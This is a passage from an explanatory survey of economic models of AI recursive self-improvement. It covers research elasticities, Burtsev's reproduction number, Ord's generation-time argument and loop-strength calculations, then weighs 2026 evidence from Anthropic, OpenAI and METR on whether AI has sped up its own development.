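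The two conflicting estimates imply different conditions for an explosion. If researchers and computing power are substitutes, the condition is that r is above 1. If they are complements, an explosion on fixed hardware requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then also be enough to cause an explosion.

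Neither estimate is reliable. The data consist of only 27 yearly observations, and some of the pay figures come from job postings. Whitfill and Wu had no records of how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was a third as much as for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed.

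One argument against the bottleneck is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method trains a model of the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, researchers can run ten times as many experiments on models of that ability. However, they may need to know what works on the next, more capable model, and experiments on that model could use all the computing power that the new method saved.

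Researchers can also learn from smaller experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. If researchers could always use experiments a thousandth of full size, they could run 1,000 times as many on the same chips. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time gain like this does not change the condition for an explosion. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

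Researchers who work more carefully could also get more from each test by catching errors before it starts and stopping it once the result is clear. Some methods, such as better instructions for existing models, take little computing to test. Millions of AI researchers would plausibly find many savings like these, though nobody knows whether they would be enough.

Another way to judge the value of extra researchers is to imagine having fewer. AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares a normal AI company with a slow one that has a fifth of the staff, a fiftieth of the time and less talented people. It guesses that the normal company would need at most about a tenth of its time to match the slow company's progress. It then imagines an automated company with 50 times the normal company's time and 50 times its staff, all world-class. If the first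 difference in labour matters so much, the second should matter a lot too.

But losing researchers may slow research more than adding them speeds it up. With an elasticity of 0.5, the example in the table implies that a tenth as many researchers would make research 5.5 times slower, while ten times as many would make it only 1.8 times faster. So even if today's laboratories would do badly with far fewer people, they might not do much better with far more.

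Training time is a separate limit, because a leading model can take three months or more to train and adding researchers doesn't make the chips run faster. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could make each run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. They expect training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it. That seems reasonable if efficiency rises quickly, but in the first months of a takeoff the delay could be longer than the rest of the cycle.

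### Copies that repeat one another

AI systems that do research may be limited by more than computing power. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that as developers use more agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), more of the work gets lost or repeated. Agents built on similar models tend to propose similar solutions. They also need someone to direct them. A researcher who had been working alone gains a lot from running three or four agents, but few people can organise 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day.

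Lambert expects AI to become very good at narrow work, such as improving a model's score on one test. But leading researchers have to make many changes work together, and people often don't find a model with a better score more useful. Companies will also keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars of computing power. He therefore expects AI to remain central to its own development for years without a fast takeoff, and progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

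The limits on human attention are good evidence about the next stage of automation, when people still assign the work. They are weaker evidence about a later stage in which AIs manage other AIs, though Lambert thinks AIs will soon have the same trouble finding enough useful tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. Better AI increases the amount of research that each chip can support, which supplies more agents. It also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, and only this second effect reduces the need for someone to direct the agents.

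The effect of repetition depends on whether it gets worse as the workforce grows. If nine-tenths of the agents' work is always wasted, 100,000 agents would make research in the field of 1,000 people 3.3 times as fast instead of ten times. But doubling the number of agents would still double the useful work, so the waste would not change r. If the wasted share instead rises with every doubling, λ is lower. So is r, which equals λ/β when research effort grows steadily. If λ were half as large for copies of an AI as for human researchers, Epoch's estimate of r for image recognition would fall from 1.4 to 0.7.

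## 2026: What sets the threshold and what sets the speed

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences separates the effect of a large research effort from the effect of feedback by giving AI research a reproduction number, R, much like the k of a nuclear chain reaction. A small gain in AI's research ability leads to larger gains in later rounds of development if R is above 1, but its effects fade if R is below 1.

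### The reproduction number

Burtsev measures AI's research ability, x, by how cheaply it can do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so each increase of 1 in x makes the tasks about 2.7 times cheaper. Ability rises at the rate

dx/dt = b × f(x) × (boost from AI)

Here b is baseline research productivity, which includes people's work and the effect of their money and computers. The term f(x) falls as the easier discoveries run out, and the boost depends on how capable the AI was one development cycle ago.

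Now suppose a laboratory makes an extra discovery that puts x slightly ahead of where it would have been, by an amount ξ. The next problems are then harder, which slows research by a proportion σξ. The AI is also better at research, which would speed research up by aξ if all of its help reached the next AI system. Only a fraction χ does, because some of the AI's ideas fail their tests and others never get tested, so the actual speed-up is χaξ. It arrives after a delay, once the improved system is at work. If v is the current pace of progress, the lead changes at the rate

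dξ/dt = −vσξ + vχaξ (with the last ξ taken one delay earlier)

The lead grows if χa is larger than σ, which gives

R = χa/σ

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, σ starts at 2, a at 3 and χ at one half, so R is 0.75. If the laboratory could use four-fifths of the AI's help instead of half, R would rise to 1.2 without any change in the AI.

The pace v cancels out because it multiplies both effects. Twice as much baseline research would improve AI assistants twice as fast, but it would also reach the harder problems twice as fast.

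If σ and χa are constant and there is no delay, Burtsev's equation becomes dA/dt = bA^p, where A is e^x and p is 1 + χa − σ. p is above 1 exactly when R is above 1, and b affects only the speed. The table starts from A = 1, with b measured per year.

| Years | p = 1.5, b = 0.5 | p = 1.5, b = 1 | p = 0.8, b = 0.5 | p = 0.8, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 4 | 1.6 | 32 |
| 2 | 4 | Infinite | 2.5 | 243 |
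| 3 | 16 | | 3.7 | 1,024 |
| 4 | Infinite | | 5.4 | 3,125 |

When p is 1.5, doubling b cuts the time to reach infinity from four years to two, but when p is 0.8, no value of b leads to infinity. Even so, the values in the right-hand column stay higher than those in the first until less than a month before the first becomes infinite. A very productive research community could therefore make AI progress look explosive for years while the feedback loop was below its threshold.

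In his paper for Forethought, Ord derives a similar result for research that AI does entirely by itself. He puts AI workers into Jones's research equation, with their number proportional to the computing power available (C) times the efficiency of the software (A). This gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Computing power appears only in the part that corresponds to b. Doubling the chips multiplies the pace by 2^λ, or 1.41 if λ is 0.5, and does not change the exponent. As before, growth is faster than exponential if r, which equals λ/β, is above 1.

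### How fast a lead grows

Above the threshold, the speed of amplification depends on the pace of research and the length of the development cycle. The next table shows solutions to Burtsev's equation for an R of 1.5 and a delay of six months. In the first row, the problems get about 10% harder each year.

| Pace of research | Time for a small lead to double |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 years |
| 10 | 2.4 years |
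| 100 | 12 months |
| 1,000 | 10.5 months |
| No limit | 10.3 months |

Ten times as much research makes amplification more than six times as fast when research is slow compared with the development cycle. Once research is already fast, extra effort adds almost no speed, because each improvement still has to pass through the cycle before it can help produce another. In this limit, the growth rate is ln R divided by the delay, the same formula as for the Chicago Pile.

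Burtsev also simulated longer periods in which discoveries get harder as AI approaches the limit of current methods. He marked two levels, one for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and one for superintelligence. AGI here means broad competence across a chosen set of tasks. He set baseline research so that AGI would take 24 years without AI feedback, roughly in line with expert forecasts.

| Strength of AI's help (a) | When R is above 1 | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
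|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | Never | 21.4 | 53 |
| 3 | Briefly, before AGI | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | From the start until after AGI | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | From the start until after superintelligence | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Nobody has measured a, and Burtsev chose these values to illustrate different outcomes, so the dates are not forecasts. The examples still show that feedback can matter a great deal even if it exceeds the threshold only briefly. In the third row, R barely exceeds 1 and falls back before AGI, but the second stage still shrinks from 72 years to 12.

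Doubling baseline research would halve both times in the top row. It would shorten the times in the bottom row by a smaller proportion, because the half-year delay makes up much more of the total. Existing capacity therefore affects both when this takeoff starts and how fast it proceeds, even though it does not affect R.

### When human research does change the threshold

v cancels only if more baseline research leaves a, χ and σ unchanged. Burtsev notes that χ could fall as research expands, if human reviewers and experimental equipment cannot keep up. Suppose AI produces 100 good ideas a month and the staff can test 50 of them. Hiring people to generate more ideas would not get more of the AI's ideas tested, but hiring enough people to test 80 would raise χ from 0.5 to 0.8, which would raise R from 0.75 to 1.2 in the earlier example.

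It also requires that AI multiplies baseline research. If b were zero, progress would stop however high R was, which suits an AI that makes people more productive but not one that can do research by itself. For the second kind of AI it is more natural to add human work, h, to the AI's own:

dA/dt = h + bA^p

The growth rate of A now rises only if AI does more than 1/p of the research. Below that share, growth slows because a fixed amount of human work adds a smaller and smaller percentage to A. The table uses p = 1.5 and b = 0.5, so the threshold is two-thirds.

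| Human work compared with AI's at the start | Level at which growth begins to accelerate | Time to reach that level | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | At once | 4 years |
| Equal | 1.6 | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 10 times | 7.4 | 9 months | 2.1 years |
| 100 times | 34 | 5 months | 1 year |

With a larger human research community, AI has to be more capable before growth accelerates, but the explosion comes sooner. Adding human work also speeds up the explosion less than it does when AI multiplies that work. Doubling the human contribution from 10 to 20 times the AI's cuts the time to infinity by 18% instead of by half. With p at 0.8, growth would never accelerate, because AI's share would have to be more than 100%.

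How researchers are organised can also matter. In Burtsev's model of several laboratories, each one gains from its own improvements and from those of the others. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 alone and each gets 0.4 from the other, their combined R is 1.1, so a lead that would fade inside either laboratory grows in the pair. A third laboratory with the same links would raise the combined R to 1.5, provided it contributed ideas the others did not already have.

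In his simulations, an open group of laboratories did 20% less baseline research than a closed group but went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years instead of 6.1. He chose the strength of the links, so the result shows only that sharing could outweigh effort. It still supports the earlier argument against isolated projects like UberTool.

### Why a loop that takes time cannot reach infinity

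Equations like dA/dt = bA^p model feedback as continuous, with every tiny improvement immediately helping with the next, but AI developers improve their systems in rounds. Ord shows that if each round takes at least some minimum time, growth can't become infinite by any particular date. If the minimum is six months, for example, at most 20 rounds fit into ten years. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite.

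The growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose a round takes six months and adds the square of the current level.

| Months | Level | Doubling time during the latest round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 6 | 2 | 6 months |
| 12 | 6 | 3.8 months |
| 18 | 42 | 2.1 months |
| 24 | 1,806 | 1.1 months |
| 30 | 3.3 million | 17 days |

The continuous version of this rule would reach infinity after six months, just as the first round finishes. In the version with rounds, the doubling time shrinks towards zero but the level never becomes infinite. A shrinking doubling time is therefore evidence of faster-than-exponential growth, but not of growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

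Ord's theorem gives two conditions for such a date. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the improvements must add up without limit. If successive generations take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on, a thousand of them take 7.5 years and a million take 14.4, but the total has no limit. Improvement then never becomes infinite in a finite time, however much each generation achieves. If they take 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ years and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Improvements of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on would then be enough, because their sum has no limit.

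It seems very unlikely that AI developers could shorten every part of the process towards zero. Ord's examples range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for improving its main training, to decades for replacing the lithography that prints the finest circuits on chips. AI could repeat the quickest loops many times a day, but he expects the gains from them to run out soon if the model and its chips stay the same. Once the slower loops approach a minimum length, growth settles into the steep exponential described earlier, or becomes linear if each round adds only a fixed amount.

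Extra researchers can still speed up progress when each generation of AI takes a minimum time. They can't make a training run finish sooner, but they may have more improvements ready for it. Four runs a year that each make AI 50% better produce a fivefold annual gain, and four that each double its ability produce a 16-fold gain. Existing factories, training methods and experiments affect how long a generation takes, while researchers affect how much it improves on the last one. Because generation time is so important, Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report it.

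He also warns that some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. An AI that stops making mistakes on a set of tasks has an infinite average time between failures, but its success rate has only reached 100%. It could still be slow, expensive or unable to do other tasks.

### A chain of elasticities

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, asks what one could measure to find out whether AI progress has crossed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The main loop has three links. More research makes training more efficient, more efficient training produces more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to research. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its result rises when its input rises by 1%. The loop can sustain an acceleration if

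(return to research) × (response of research to AI capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set r, the return to research, at 1, the earlier estimate for research inputs that triple each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Based on past models, the last elasticity appears to be about 6.5 if the index is converted from a logarithmic scale. This means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

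The missing number is how much each point increases research effort. It has to be about 15%, because seven successive increases of 15% roughly triple research effort, and when r is 1, that tripling is just enough to triple efficiency again in the same time.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when it gave engineers almost no benefit. A fourfold rise in productivity over 16 points is 9% growth per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency would multiply research effort by only 1.9 instead of three, and the whole loop would have a strength of 0.56.

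Under the outside-source formula, a loop of this strength would still eventually make efficiency grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would from growing outside inputs alone.

The calculation is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high. If the true figure were twofold, the gain would be only 4% per point. They also expect the gain per point to be rising. For example, if productivity took 12 points to double and four more to double again, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the recent gain would be 19%, which is above the threshold.

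The threshold is just as uncertain. If r is 1.6, the earlier estimate for inputs that double each year, each point would need to add only about 10%. Ord's result is another reason for caution, because we cannot tell from a loop's strength over a short period whether it will stay strong.

Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways it might weaken. AI may improve only some of the algorithms that training requires. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them nearly free, training becomes about twice as efficient and then stops improving, which they call a growth spurt. Some better algorithms also work only in large training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would eventually get nothing more from them. And AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work.

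The existing human workforce affects the middle link. If laboratories divide their budgets sensibly, how much research responds to AI capability depends on the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Older estimates suggest that one more point on the index is equivalent to having between 16% and 35% more AI workers. At 35%, the loop would reach its threshold only if running AI took up about half of all research spending. At 16%, it would fall just short even if running AI took up all of that spending. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the current share.

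### Feedback through chips and money

More capable AI can also earn money that pays for more chips, and it can help people design better ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors that improve one another and an economy that finances them all. In this model, growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

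Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition in the same way, adding the strength of the loops that run through money to the strength of the main loop. The total has to exceed 1. With the main loop at 0.56, the others need to supply 0.44. A company whose budget for training chips rose by about 7% with each point on the index would meet this condition, even without counting its spending on data and experiments. But this assumes that money buys chips immediately and at a steady price. AI companies also get much of their money from investors, so their budgets depend on expectations as well as on what AI can do.

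Davidson and colleagues' best-known result comes from a simulation based on past trends in AI. If AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the same model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold at 13% if AI automates an equal share of tasks in every sector. That is below the 20% at which Open Philanthropy's measure of takeoff begins. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

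These low figures depend on assuming that a shortage of work only people can do never holds up the work AI can do. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but the six-year simulation leaves them out. They find that even with these bottlenecks, growth can become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, though an economy only just above the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity.

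Ord's argument about generation time also applies to the six-year date. If a new generation of chip factories takes two years to build, only three generations can be built in six years, so growth could be extraordinary by then but not infinite.

### Doubling the number of human researchers

Suppose the number of human researchers doubles and AI stays the same. In Burtsev's basic model, progress becomes up to twice as fast and R doesn't change. Davidson and colleagues' threshold doesn't change either, because it depends on labour's share of the economy, the returns to research and the share of tasks that AI does. For Ord, the extra people affect whether growth can reach infinity only if they keep shortening the rounds.

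Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, the extra people could strengthen or weaken the loop, depending on how well AI can replace them. The table starts with people and AI contributing equally to research. It uses an r of 1 and the higher estimate of the value of an index point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.98. It leaves out computing power for experiments.

| How people and AI combine | Research effort after the number of people doubles | AI's share of the contribution | Strength of the loop |
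|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace people, so their work adds up | 1.5 times | 33% | 0.65 |
| AI multiplies what people do | 1.41 times | 50% | 0.98 |
| Each is a poor substitute for the other (elasticity of 0.5) | 1.33 times | 67% | 1.3 |

Adding people speeds up research in every row, but its effect on the loop differs. The loop gets weaker in the top row, where AI can replace people, because the AI's improvements matter less when there are more people. It gets stronger in the bottom row, where AI can't replace people, because adding them relieves a shortage that was holding the AI back. Burtsev, and Davidson and colleagues, get a fixed threshold because their basic models correspond to the middle row.

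As AI improves, its share in the top row keeps rising, so the loop eventually crosses the threshold however many people there are. A larger human workforce only means that AI must become more capable before this happens. In the bottom row, AI's share falls as it improves because human work becomes the scarce part, and the loop weakens unless the human workforce grows or AI learns to do more of the human tasks. Laboratories where people still choose and check most of the AI's work are probably closer to the bottom row.

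## 2026: How much of AI research AI does, and whether progress has sped up

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers cited some of these figures in a paper warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and compress years of progress into months or less. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all of whom wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

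Anthropic reports that AI's share of the code the company approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. The second figure depends partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models of how much of each piece of work AI had done.

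Ramez Naam, who used Intel as an example of slow self-improvement in 2014, returned to the subject in a September 2026 essay for the blog Noahpinion. He notes that Anthropic's models at least collaborate on more than 90% of the company's research tasks, and that Anthropic reported no cases of AI completing such tasks entirely by itself.

### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Suppose a set of research projects used to take people 100 hours, and human time limits the pace. The table shows how much faster research becomes under different assumptions about the work AI takes over.

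| What AI does | Human hours left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Leads tasks that used to take 26 hours, with no supervision | 74 | 1.35 times |
| Leads the same tasks, but supervising them takes a fifth as long as doing them | 79 | 1.26 times |
| Leads 26% of the tasks, but only short ones that used to take 10 hours | 90 | 1.11 times |
| Leads tasks that used to take 26 hours and halves the time people need for another 64 hours' work | 42 | 2.4 times |

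A 26% share is consistent with all four rows. The last row shows that AI's help with tasks people still lead could matter more than the tasks it leads. A 26% share is also consistent with no speed-up. If people still do their 100 hours of work and AI adds minor experiments that would have taken them another 35 hours, AI does 26% of the total without saving anyone any time.

OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring what AI can do alone. The company grouped research tasks by how long a person would need for them and recorded how often its models succeeded with and without human help. Naam reports that the models completed without help 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Across the first seven months of 2026 as a whole, their success rate dropped to 80% when tasks reached about 15 minutes in length, and July's results were similar.

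Long projects need much higher reliability than this. If a four-hour task consists of 16 steps, each with an 86% chance of success, and any failure ruins the task, AI completes it only 9% of the time. Real systems correct some of their mistakes, so they may do better.

On standard tests, AI seems far more reliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. In the same simple model, that requires 98% success on each 15-minute step. Naam extended METR's results to newer models using Epoch's Capabilities Index, and expected OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to complete 80% of four-hour tasks. Four hours is 16 times the 15 minutes in OpenAI's own records, so he concluded that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the tests suggest.

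He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. The gap also warrants caution because researchers may step in for convenience, even when the AI would eventually have succeeded. They may also give better models harder work, which would keep the success rate flat while the models improved.

AI can also save a lot of time without working alone. For example, if a task takes a person 15 minutes, checking the AI's attempt takes five, and the person has to redo the 14% of tasks that fail, the average time falls to about seven minutes. So although OpenAI's results are strong evidence that people are still necessary, they are weak evidence that AI has not made those people much faster.

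### More code and more research

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, used this figure to estimate how much more productive researchers had become. He found that if each line of code was as useful as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

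A simplified calculation shows why the estimate is well below eight and what it depends on. If researchers benefit from more code and keep dividing their time the same way, output is multiplied by 8 raised to the power of coding's share of that time, as shown in the middle column of the table. The right-hand column is for the case where each project needs a fixed amount of code, which AI now writes instantly.

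| Share of time that researchers used to spend coding | Output if more code is useful | Output if each project needs a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 times | 1.25 times |
| 40% | 2.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 3.5 times | 2.5 times |

In the right-hand column, the amount of code rises only as fast as research output, so it does not rise eightfold in any of these cases. The actual eightfold increase suggests that researchers found uses for much more code, or that AI writes longer code for the same job. If AI's code is longer, Kwa's assumption is wrong and the true gain is smaller.

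Because the amount of code has increased eightfold, people still write 1.6 times as much as they used to if AI writes 80% of it, and 0.8 times as much if AI writes 90%. In either case, most of AI's code would add to human work rather than replace it.

### Estimates by staff

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 researchers about how much AI helped them. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one of them thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

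In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

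The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The new figures came from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered them very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort, and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

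Even if the staff were right, research might speed up by much less than a factor of 12. In the earlier example of a compute bottleneck with an elasticity of 0.5, making researchers 12 times as productive would make research only 1.85 times as fast. The staff's estimate is therefore consistent with the pace of progress only doubling, but it is poor evidence of whether the pace has doubled.

### Evidence on the pace of progress

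Test scores measure progress more directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But people developed reasoning models, so their success is evidence of faster progress but not of self-improvement.

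*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the jump on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index made by Mythos Preview, which was released the same month and only two months after the company's previous leading model. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Todd calculated that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the jump. Anthropic did not describe the research behind the gains, so outsiders cannot verify its claim. If Anthropic was right, a sudden gain that looked like the start of a takeoff came mainly from human research capacity.

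Later in the year, Anthropic's own estimates of AI's effect on its research speed became larger, or at least less certain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said it might plausibly have passed two. METR read both versions and calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

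The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

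This conclusion rests partly on the company's version of the Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index is logarithmic, so the growth rate itself rose.

The result depends on which models METR counts. An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. The blogger thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that the pace jumped once, at Mythos, and did not otherwise change.

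Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR says the gap between this and Anthropic's figure may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

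METR lists further reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

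Progress can speed up once without continuing to accelerate. Suppose an index of AI capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year and then rises by 19 in one year. After a single jump to a higher pace, it would gain about 9.5 points in each half of that year. If the pace climbed steadily, it might gain 7 points in the first half and 12 in the second. A single jump could come from a useful new tool, while a steady climb could be the start of an intelligence explosion. The two patterns are hard to tell apart with only a few new models each year and some error in every score.

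### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Its staff guess that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, although they think other causes played a large part in late 2025. Besides training compute, possible causes other than AI include hiring more people and giving researchers more chips for experiments.

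METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends heavily on computing power. For example, a company needs four times as much research work to double its pace if the duplication exponent is 0.5, and 5.7 times as much if it is 0.4. Few companies could expand their human staff that quickly without hiring less suitable people, so AI is a plausible source of the extra work.

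The interviews partly support this explanation. Staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people, and that it could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Existing human capacity at Anthropic was therefore still more than a small addition to AI's own work.

Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the information that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report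 with the company's own analysis, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping.

METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These precautions make deliberate bias less likely, but they don't make up for the missing data. McCandlish's agreement is weak confirmation because he works for Anthropic and was interpreting the same evidence as METR.

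### Whether the loop is close to sustaining itself

In his September essay, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 1, the loop's present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. Under the outside-source formula, a loop that weak makes progress only 11% to 25% faster than without feedback.

METR's figures suggest a stronger loop. For example, if the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI supplies 0.72 of the 1.9, or 38%. This share equals the strength of the loop if the system has reached a steady state.

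| New pace compared with the old | Pace without AI's contribution | Strength of the loop | Increase needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 | 0.18 | 5.4 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.18 | 0.38 | 2.6 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 | 0.53 | 1.9 times |

Only the top row, at the low end of METR's range, is consistent with Naam's view. The bottom row is close to the 0.56 that follows from Cunningham and colleagues' figures. No row reaches the threshold, so by this calculation Anthropic's progress would still slow down if people stopped contributing.

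The conversion is crude and could be wrong in either direction. It understates the strength of the loop if AI's recent improvements have not yet had their full effect on research, and overstates it if AI gave researchers a single large boost that further improvements would not repeat. The calculation also ignores any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

Naam had less evidence because he wrote before METR published its assessment. He said better data was needed and that he could prove to be another forecaster who underestimated AI. Noah Smith, who runs the blog, called himself agnostic about a singularity and doubted that the dispute matters much in practice, since he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects with or without one.

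The speed of the change also surprised people closer to the field. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

But a stronger loop today would not settle Naam's wider argument about where AI can keep improving without people. He expects it to become superhuman in fields such as chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming, where a computer can generate endless practice problems and check every answer. In other fields he expects progress with diminishing returns, and he doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. METR's main measure concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, so it could show rapid progress even if Naam is right about those other fields.

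In November OpenAI classified a public model as highly capable at AI research for the first time. According to the model's system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework set this threshold at roughly the effect of giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. If that amounts to doubling the research staff, a duplication exponent of 0.5 implies 41% faster research. The classification describes what the model can do, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has achieved this speedup.

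The new model is also cheaper to use, which can enlarge research capacity even when ability stays the same. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work in a computer terminal, at less than a third of the cost. A laboratory with a fixed budget could run more than three times as many attempts, though the compute bottleneck could limit what it gains from them.

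### Forecasts from the current figures

The September warning cites tentative extrapolations that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Suppose such a project takes a person three months, or about 480 hours. The length of task that AI can complete would then have to double about every 3.7 months, starting from Mythos Preview's three hours in the spring of 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the doubling time since 2024 at three to four months at an 80% success rate, so the forecast roughly continues the recent trend.

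The date looks much more ambitious if the starting point is OpenAI's 15-minute research tasks. Task length would then have to double about every two months, and OpenAI found no clear increase by July. How ambitious the date is therefore depends heavily on whether standard tests or everyday research tasks are the better guide.

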